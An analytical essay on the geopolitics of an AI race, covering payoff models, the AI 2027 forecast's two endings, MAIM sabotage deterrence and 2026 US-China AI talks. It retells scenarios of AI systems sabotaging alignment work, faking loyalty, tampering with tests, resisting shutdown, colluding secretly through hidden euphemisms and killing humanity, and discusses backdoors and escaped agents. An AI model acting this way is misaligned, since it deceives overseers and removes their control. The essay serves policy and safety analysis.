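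### Why fear of domination encourages racing

Supporters of racing can accept most of these doubts and still want to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. Their case is that an elected government that dominated the world might leave other countries alone or encourage them to become democratic, whereas an authoritarian one could spread surveillance, abolish free elections and perhaps never be removed. Katzke and Futerman agree that an American-led world would be better if the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they question whether it would.

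Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score each outcome to show how their objections change the decision. Only the order of the scores matters.

| Stage of the argument | Neither state races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After lowering the chance of a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

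In the top two rows, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the bottom row, racing scores the same as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. The philosophers conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in that row, which is true only in the strict sense, because racing never scores worse than restraint. A state that holds back while its rival races scores zero, which represents the fear of domination, and this is enough to keep a cautious government in the race. A state in the two-state model also accepts more danger to avoid losing when the loser keeps less.

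Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claims that cooperation would bring benefits of its own, which would make mutual restraint better than racing alone, and that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 they did not think an AGI race had really begun, and warned that American racing could persuade China to start one. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

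A state that cannot win the race may prefer to stop it. Katzke and Futerman argue that if Chinese leaders expected American superintelligence to defeat their nuclear deterrent, they might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping that neither side would let it become a nuclear war. The United States needs good security to keep its lead, but that security could increase the danger, because China has more reason to attack if it cannot steal the technology. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

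The danger remains when several states have AGI. The LessWrong post on solving alignment argues that whoever attacks first would probably win, because a hidden AI could improve itself and develop new weapons before anyone noticed. According to the post, a few governments with AGI might coexist for a time, but the risk would grow with each additional owner. The argument depends on the uncertain assumptions that attack is easier than defence and that large projects can stay hidden. But a government that believed them would have reason to strike early even if every AI system was perfectly obedient.

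The race is therefore more dangerous if someone can win it. Rivals who expect a shared catastrophe have a common interest in stopping, but if the winner could dominate the others, each has a reason to get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is most plausible when the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. Safeguards against a coup would not make that promise credible, because a law that stopped an American president from using robot soldiers against Americans could still allow him to use them against China.

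## AI 2027: a state that profits from its rival's misaligned AI

A state with obedient AI could dominate a rival without fighting if the rival's own AI changed sides. This happens in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in the form of a story by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, highly ranked forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues. In that ending, China loses control of its AI and the United States profits, whereas in the other, misaligned AI kills almost everyone.

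### One story, two endings

The story follows two fictional competitors, the American company OpenBrain and the Chinese company DeepCent. In February 2027 China steals an OpenBrain model, which helps China stay within a few months of the lead. By September OpenBrain's Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and is secretly trying to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their alignment work, and someone leaks their warning to the New York Times. A committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to slow down, with DeepCent only two months behind.

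In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves it, and officials come to rely on the successor throughout the government and the armed forces. China's AI is misaligned too. The two countries eventually make peace by agreeing to replace both systems with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that it serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. This ending illustrates the no-winner argument, since both governments lose everything at the same time, whichever was ahead.

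### How the United States comes out ahead

In the slowdown ending, the vote is again six to four, but in favour of caution. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside experts. The isolated copies tell contradictory lies about their research, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds Safer-1, a weaker model that has to reason in English so people can read its plans. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot unnoticed. Researchers use what they learn from it to build an aligned successor by January 2028.

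OpenBrain loses its lead in the process. But the President has shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and had most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. The company now has half the world's AI computing power, five times as much as DeepCent, and slowly pulls ahead again. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind. China's leaders settle for an alignment method that they expect to take little time, and it fails.

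By June both countries have superhuman AI and are building robot armies. The American system, Safer-4, suspects that China's DeepCent-2 is faking its loyalty. American diplomats say they can prove it if China lets them examine the model, but Chinese officials fear a trick. They do use China's older models to run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes, though it may have tampered with the tests.

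In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that it might do this through euphemisms in its public writing, which Safer-4 would understand but people could not verify. DeepCent-2 admits that it doesn't care about China at all. It wants to accumulate power and computers and work on interesting research problems forever. The two systems divide the resources of space according to their strength, so Safer-4 gets most of them. DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do almost anything it likes on Earth, and will agree to the overthrow of the Chinese government in exchange for an extra few percent of space.

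Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want, and both governments sign it. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China. The government tries to suppress them, but its own AI sabotages the attempts, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

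| Party | What it gets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The American committee | Command of the strongest AI, and through it most of space and a dominant position on Earth | Perhaps its power, if it later hands control to Congress |
| Other Americans | Peace, medical cures and a basic income | Any direct say over the AI, unless the committee steps back |
| The Chinese government | About two years of peace | Power |
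| Chinese citizens | Elections and prosperity | Independence from the United States |
| DeepCent-2 | A minority share of space | The chance of taking everything |
| Other countries | An end to poverty | Much of their independence |

### Who governs afterwards

The committee that commands Safer-4 has 10 to 20 members, a mix of technology executives and government officials, including the President. It allows a mostly fair election in 2028. But Kokotajlo and colleagues think this arrangement cannot last, because people would eventually realise how much power the committee has. The committee would then have to give up that power or use the AI to end democracy, and *AI 2027* leaves open which it does. Members who want to share power could alert Congress. Others might cling to it because they fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes.

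The notes compare the committee to the misaligned AIs of the race ending, because each gets to shape all later generations as it pleases. Rodriguez and Cox accordingly describe the forecast as ending in either extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". The forecasters do not recommend the slowdown ending. In their 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want all the major powers to join such a deal.

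### What China's failure adds

Most of what the United States wins comes from having the stronger AI. A loyal but equally weak DeepCent-2 would presumably have secured a similar minority share of space for China, but it would not have betrayed the Chinese government. DeepCent-2's misalignment therefore gives the United States regime change in Beijing in exchange for little, and spares it from facing a robot army loyal to China. In the two-state model, the relative gain is large and almost no damage spills over.

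The story also gives an example for a part of the table of outcomes that looked nearly empty, where an owner never regains control but the harm stays mostly with the owner. A stronger AI stops the runaway system, DeepCent-2, at the border. For this to happen, DeepCent-2 must do no great damage before the deal, be willing to bargain, and keep its side. The American AI must be both loyal and stronger.

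### Whether a misaligned AI would make a deal and keep it

DeepCent-2 is easy to bargain with because it wants things that are plentiful in space. An AI that wanted the Earth itself would demand more. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that it is very hard to predict what an AI's goals will be. *AI 2027* has its AIs pursue things like power and knowledge for their own sake, and he recalled giving that guess a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The case for bargaining doesn't depend entirely on that guess, because a system that would probably lose a fight has reason to trade as long as the other side can offer something it wants.

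An American AI could make the same trade. In the story, American officials worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, then returned with mostly native armies and destroyed the city. The adversary should worry too, because Tlaxcala also came under Spanish rule.

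Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a way to enforce their agreement. Consensus-1, an AI whose overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, also appears in this ending. Both countries replace their old chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, moving at the same pace and starting with the most important chips. Once most of the chips on both sides have been replaced, a country that wanted to attack would first have to defeat its own machines.

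This is an ingenious answer to the problem of trust, but people would have to rely on the AIs to check the design. The replacement also takes several months, and either side might find a way to cheat in that time. Even if the mechanism works, it binds the winner, because Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later orders or attempts to retrain it. By Aguirre's definition of control, the United States would have lost control of the AI that guaranteed its victory.

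### Whether the American AI would be loyal and stronger

In the slowdown ending, the White House knows about the secret bargain only because Safer-4 describes it. Officials in the race ending also have a popular treaty and an AI that explains everything convincingly, but that AI has betrayed them. A government in this position could not tell from the deal alone whether its AI had won over the rival's AI with concessions or joined forces with it.

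A state that profits from its rival's misaligned AI would have to rely on the alignment work done beforehand, and Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". In that ending, OpenBrain's researchers have only a few months, and AI systems write most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Lifland said on AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took much longer to solve, but could not find one with realistic geopolitics.

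AI 2027 may make even the first step, shutting down Agent-4, too easy. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), a follow-up on the team's blog, drops the assumption that OpenBrain can simply shut Agent-4 down and explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted. It also gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind.

That closer race looks more like the real one. The original forecast put other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that the leading American companies are within two months of each other. A company that slowed down to fix its AI would soon fall behind its American rivals. The United States would stay ahead of China only if the government stopped those rivals too, or if their AI was also safe. In the story, the President's takeover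 solves this problem and supplies the extra computing power that makes Safer-4 stronger than DeepCent-2. Without the takeover, the United States might have several superhuman systems, some of them misaligned and looking for partners of their own.

### Whether the damage would spread first

DeepCent-2 does no serious harm before it makes its offer, which requires an unusual combination of disloyalty and patience. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no long-term plan and nothing to bargain with. A clumsy system might similarly cause a disaster before anyone could negotiate with it.

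A capable AI could do far worse. When OpenBrain asks Safer-3, the predecessor of Safer-4, what is the most dangerous thing it could do, Safer-3 describes how to make an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. China's AI is not far behind at that point. If DeepCent-2 could threaten to release such an organism, it might demand much more than a minority share of space.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the forecast exaggerates this danger. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he argues that death by engineered disease is far from certain, because the defenders would also have technology well beyond today's. He wants people's own devices to run AI that is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone. His reply doesn't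 apply to the slowdown ending, where the Americans have loyal AI and Buterin's defences might work. But if American alignment failed, the United States could lose both its protection from DeepCent-2 and its gains from the bargain.

Human leaders could also cause a disaster before a misaligned AI does. China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Safer-3 warns that an all-out race might lead to nuclear war, but the President chooses to race. The United States profits partly because China does not attack before its own AI betrays it.

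### What the forecast can show

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe step by step how a state could profit from a rival's runaway superintelligence. No step contradicts another, so the story shows that this outcome is coherent. A defender of the no-winner argument can no longer say that nobody could describe it. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. But all of this is weak evidence of how two superintelligences would really negotiate, and *AI 2027* compares predicting such strategies to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

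The story also does not show that the outcome is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then asked what would most likely happen if people stayed in control instead, so the slowdown ending assumes success. As a purely illustrative calculation, suppose the outcome requires that the misaligned AI bargains, that it keeps the deal, that the American AI is loyal and stronger, and that no disaster comes first. If each condition has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 24 percent. At 50 percent each, it is 6 percent. The chance of any profit at all could be higher, because a state might also profit from a rival's failure in other ways.

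The forecast's accuracy so far is little evidence for or against its endings. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on measures such as coding tests, revenue and computing power. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and research staff slows as they expect. An expert quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* expects "enormous inertia in the real world" to delay such a transformation.

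If AI capabilities leapt ahead more slowly, a few months' lead would be worth less, so the American AI would have less power in any bargain. Observers might also be unable to tell whether anyone's AI was loyal by then. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a prediction that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

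## Sabotage or help: how to treat a rival's unsafe project

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States benefits because China's AI betrays its owner before China attacks. A real government might not wait to see how a rival's project turned out. It could try to sabotage the project or offer to help make the system safe. The better choice depends largely on who would suffer if the project failed.

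### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument for sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to be the first to get superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

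Some argue that a rival's project threatens other states whether or not the rival can control its system. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate the rest. Other states would therefore act before the project was finished.

Their escalation ladder begins with spying on developers. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt a model's training or make its chips fail more often. After that, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre. The final steps are attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

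Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, because AI projects are easy to disrupt in other ways. A state could not easily protect its project by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

They believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but they want governments to make it more stable. They propose that each side explain its escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and that companies build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help states distinguish a data centre used to pursue superintelligence from one that runs consumer services, and the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections.

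It is uncertain whether states would behave this way. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the prediction into three claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold.

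These are one researcher's judgments. His reasons for doubt are that China might fear retaliation, might expect to catch up by copying American models, and would have trouble deciding when to attack. Because AI research is automated gradually, the United States could expand its projects in small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war. But Delaney notes that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make NATO shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

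### The assumption of shared damage

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state that loses control of its AI "jeopardizes the security of all states". This is the equal-harm claim of the no-winner argument. They think a state that lets AI research run itself at full speed would probably lose control, and they want governments to accept far less risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of more than one in ten.

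Delaney lists a similar claim among the reasons China might feel threatened, though he does not endorse every argument he collects. The claim is that a misaligned American superintelligence could disempower both countries, which would be "no better for China" than American dominance. If the two outcomes were equally bad for China, it would not care whether American researchers solved alignment, because only stopping the project would help. If loss of control were worse, perhaps because it meant extinction, China would have reason to help the Americans keep control, even at the risk of being subordinate to them.

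If the damage from a failure would be local, MAIM loses one of its two justifications. A state would still need to protect itself from its rival's success, but no longer from its rival's accident. The case for sabotage would then depend on the rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racers overestimate. If a project offered only a modest advantage and its failures would harm only its own country, other states would have little reason to risk a war by sabotaging it.

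### When to help, stand aside or sabotage

The two-state model can show how the choice changes. Suppose a rival will finish first unless somebody stops it, and its system has a probability *p* of escaping control. A state that stands aside can expect:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *W*) + *p*(*G* − *fC*)

The first part covers the rival's safe victory and the second covers its failure. Let *p* be 20 percent and a disaster be five times as bad as a safe win is good. Help with safety halves *p*. Sabotage stops the project and returns both states to an even, careful contest, which is worth 1 − *W*/2 to each, minus the harm from retaliation and the risk of war. In the cases with local damage, the rival's weakness is worth 0.5 to the state. All the numbers are invented.

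| The rival's project | Stand aside | Help | Sabotage, before its costs | Highest cost at which sabotage is still worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), shared damage | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Winner takes all, local damage | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Winner takes all, no risk of failure | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Modest advantage (*W* = 0.3), shared damage | −0.44 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
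| Modest advantage, local damage | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Modest advantage, no risk of failure | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Sabotage looks good before we count its downsides because the example assumes it always works. The last column is more informative. If war would be as bad as a shared AI disaster, a state facing the project in the first row could accept up to a 20 percent chance that sabotage would start a war. With a modest advantage and local damage, it could accept only about a 3 percent chance.

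A state does much better by helping its rival than by doing nothing when damage is shared. If damage is local and the winner takes all, helping slightly harms the state that does it, because it makes the rival's victory more likely. In general, helping benefits a state when 1 − *W* is greater than *G* − *fC*, and a state hopes its rival will fail when the reverse is true.

If a rival's project is sure to stay under control, safety researchers have nothing to fix. Other states must then either accept the rival's victory or try to prevent it, and their decision depends on how much the winner could take from them.

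A higher risk of failure in the rival's project strengthens the case for sabotage if the damage would be shared, but weakens it if the damage would be local and the winner takes all, because the rival may ruin itself without anyone's intervention.

A verified pause would be worth as much as successful sabotage in every row, without the downsides of an attack. MAIM is therefore most attractive as a way to bring a reluctant rival to an agreement.

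### Sabotage that causes the accident

Covert sabotage might damage a project without stopping it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that attackers could corrupt a model's training data or weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the finished system perform badly. But the same interference could weaken the training that makes the system obey, or break the software that monitors it. The owner might then release a system that was still capable but less safe. Developers could easily overlook the cause, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it helps hide the sabotage.

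Delaney mentions that China could insert hidden backdoors into American models, or claim to have done so, which might make Americans hesitate to use the models for military work. A real backdoor would give someone other than the owner a way to direct a very powerful system, and a third party or the system itself might discover the backdoor. NotPetya was malware much simpler than such a system, and its makers could not confine it to its target.

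The threat of an attack could also make a project harder to control. Delaney suggests that people who prefer an American victory to a standoff should support stronger data centres and training spread over many sites. These measures would protect the project from China but might make it harder for the owner to shut the system down in an emergency.

Suppose that, in the first row of the table, a failed attempt at sabotage leaves the project running and raises its risk of disaster from 20 to 40 percent. Sabotage would then need at least a 60 percent chance of success to be better than offering help, even if nobody retaliated. If failed attempts did not affect safety, a one-in-three chance would be enough.

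A state that expected an AI accident to harm only its rival might welcome one. It could even try to cause one, hoping to cripple the rival with the rival's own AI. If it misjudged how far the damage would spread, it would also suffer from the disaster it had caused.

### Judging a project from outside

A government would have to choose its policy before it knew how a rival's project would fail, or whether it would fail at all. Spies might learn how advanced the system was, but Delaney points out that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development. Even the system's owner may know little about what it is doing. OpenAI, for example, took 11 days to discover that its agents had escaped. A system that was good at deceiving its owner would probably deceive foreign observers too.

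This uncertainty favours helping over standing aside. In the winner-takes-all example, helping raises a state's payoff by 0.5 if the damage would be shared and lowers it by 0.05 if the damage would be local. A state that can't tell which is true should therefore help if it puts the chance of shared damage above one in 11. These payoffs apply only if help makes the rival's system safer without making it more powerful, which may be hard to arrange.

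Uncertainty is less help in deciding whether sabotage is worthwhile. A state could start by spying and put off anything more drastic, but it might then miss its chance to act. Better information would require the rival to be more open, which carries its own risks. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the strongest possible security, so that foreign governments could see what they were doing. But weaker security would also let those governments steal the models, which would make the race closer.

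### Sharing safety methods

Rivals have helped each other with dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides benefited from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

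AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology itself. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It can make a model safer, but it also improves the model's performance. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperation. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give a rival the opportunity to do harm. They compare these risks across four areas:

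| Area of cooperation | Main dangers | Possible precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems and computing power | Inspectors learn about hardware and its weaknesses; a hidden flaw lets a state fake compliance | Develop the tools openly and reward people who find flaws |
| Shared protocols, including standards for reporting incidents | States push for standards that favour their own companies | Stick to knowledge that all sides already have |
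| Shared computers and research software | A rival uses them to build more capable AI or tampers with them | Share only high-level testing software |
| Methods for testing AI systems | Techniques that reveal a model's full abilities also help a rival improve its own | Avoid tests related to weapons or hacking |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation, but they assess only the risks of cooperating and leave the benefits to later research. These areas may not be where cooperation helps most. Verification can show what a rival is building, and a protocol can specify when the rival's engineers should stop, but neither makes a badly aligned system obey.

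Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further, recommending that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not. Chinese companies would then be less likely to lose control of their models, some of which anyone can download for free. Publishing a method also avoids one of the dangers in the table, because the recipient can inspect it for tricks. In *AI 2027*, Chinese officials refuse an American offer to examine their AI because they fear such tricks.

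The American think tank also claims that better alignment is not a long-term competitive advantage, which is doubtful if the race is for superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the United States wins partly because its AI is loyal and China's is not. An American government that expected this outcome would have a strong reason to keep its alignment methods secret. A method that makes an AI follow orders would also make that AI more useful for domination.

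Help with safety might therefore have to come with limits on how the winner could use its system. Delaney considers whether the United States could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without this rule. He thinks Washington may be unwilling to accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the AI really had this rule.

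### The case against AI arms control

Opponents of AI arms control argue that an agreement would restrain only the countries that kept it. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument against a voluntary moratorium, which they expect states to break without reliable verification and the threat of force. Armed forces want some of the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

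Verification might reduce this problem but make sabotage easier. An inspector who confirms how many chips a data centre contains may also learn how its power and security systems work, which would be useful to a saboteur if the agreement broke down. Even talks can be used to gather intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

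The opponents are right that a broken agreement could do great harm. But in the two-state model's payoff table, if the damage would be shared, a state that pauses while its rival secretly races could recover only about a tenth of its loss by racing as well. Most of the loss comes from the rival's decision to race, and refusing to sign might not have prevented that. If the damage would be local, racing as well would add to the state's loss.

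The objection is also much stronger against a pause than against smaller forms of cooperation. A country that shares information about accidents can keep developing AI, so it loses little if the other country shares less. But because development continues, this kind of cooperation does little to slow a race.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

In late April, three American researchers travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control over AI with officials, academics and companies. None had a government role, but two had worked on national security for the US government. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe the researchers' message as a "strategic choice" to cooperate on a risk that neither country could manage alone. In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing to hold new talks on AI safety.

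The July attack by OpenAI's agents made the subject more urgent. The Center for American Progress suggests that China's leaders probably worry more about an American company losing control of its AI than a Chinese company doing so, because they think they can manage their own industry. An AI that caused chaos across China could also threaten the Communist Party's rule. If this account is right, Beijing expects an American failure to harm China too, and so has a selfish reason to want American AI to be safe.

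China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the countries' first AI dialogue, but their governments had already held one in Geneva in May 2024.

On 25 September, after a second summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or specifies what a government must report, whereas the nuclear convention that followed Chernobyl did both.

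Even a vague channel could be useful if sabotage is a real possibility. If a country's AI broke into foreign computers, the country could explain that it had not ordered an attack. It could also ask whether a rival was responsible if its project suddenly failed, though it might not believe the answer.

Bessent gave more detail on the plans on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues consider testing one of the more difficult areas, but officials could avoid much of the danger by discussing general procedures and leaving out tests for hacking or weapons.

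Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance.

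The military agreement concerns decisions that people deliberately hand to machines, so it would not stop a system from escaping its developer. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or timetable.

The two countries kept competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. After the trip, Bessent said American companies still needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
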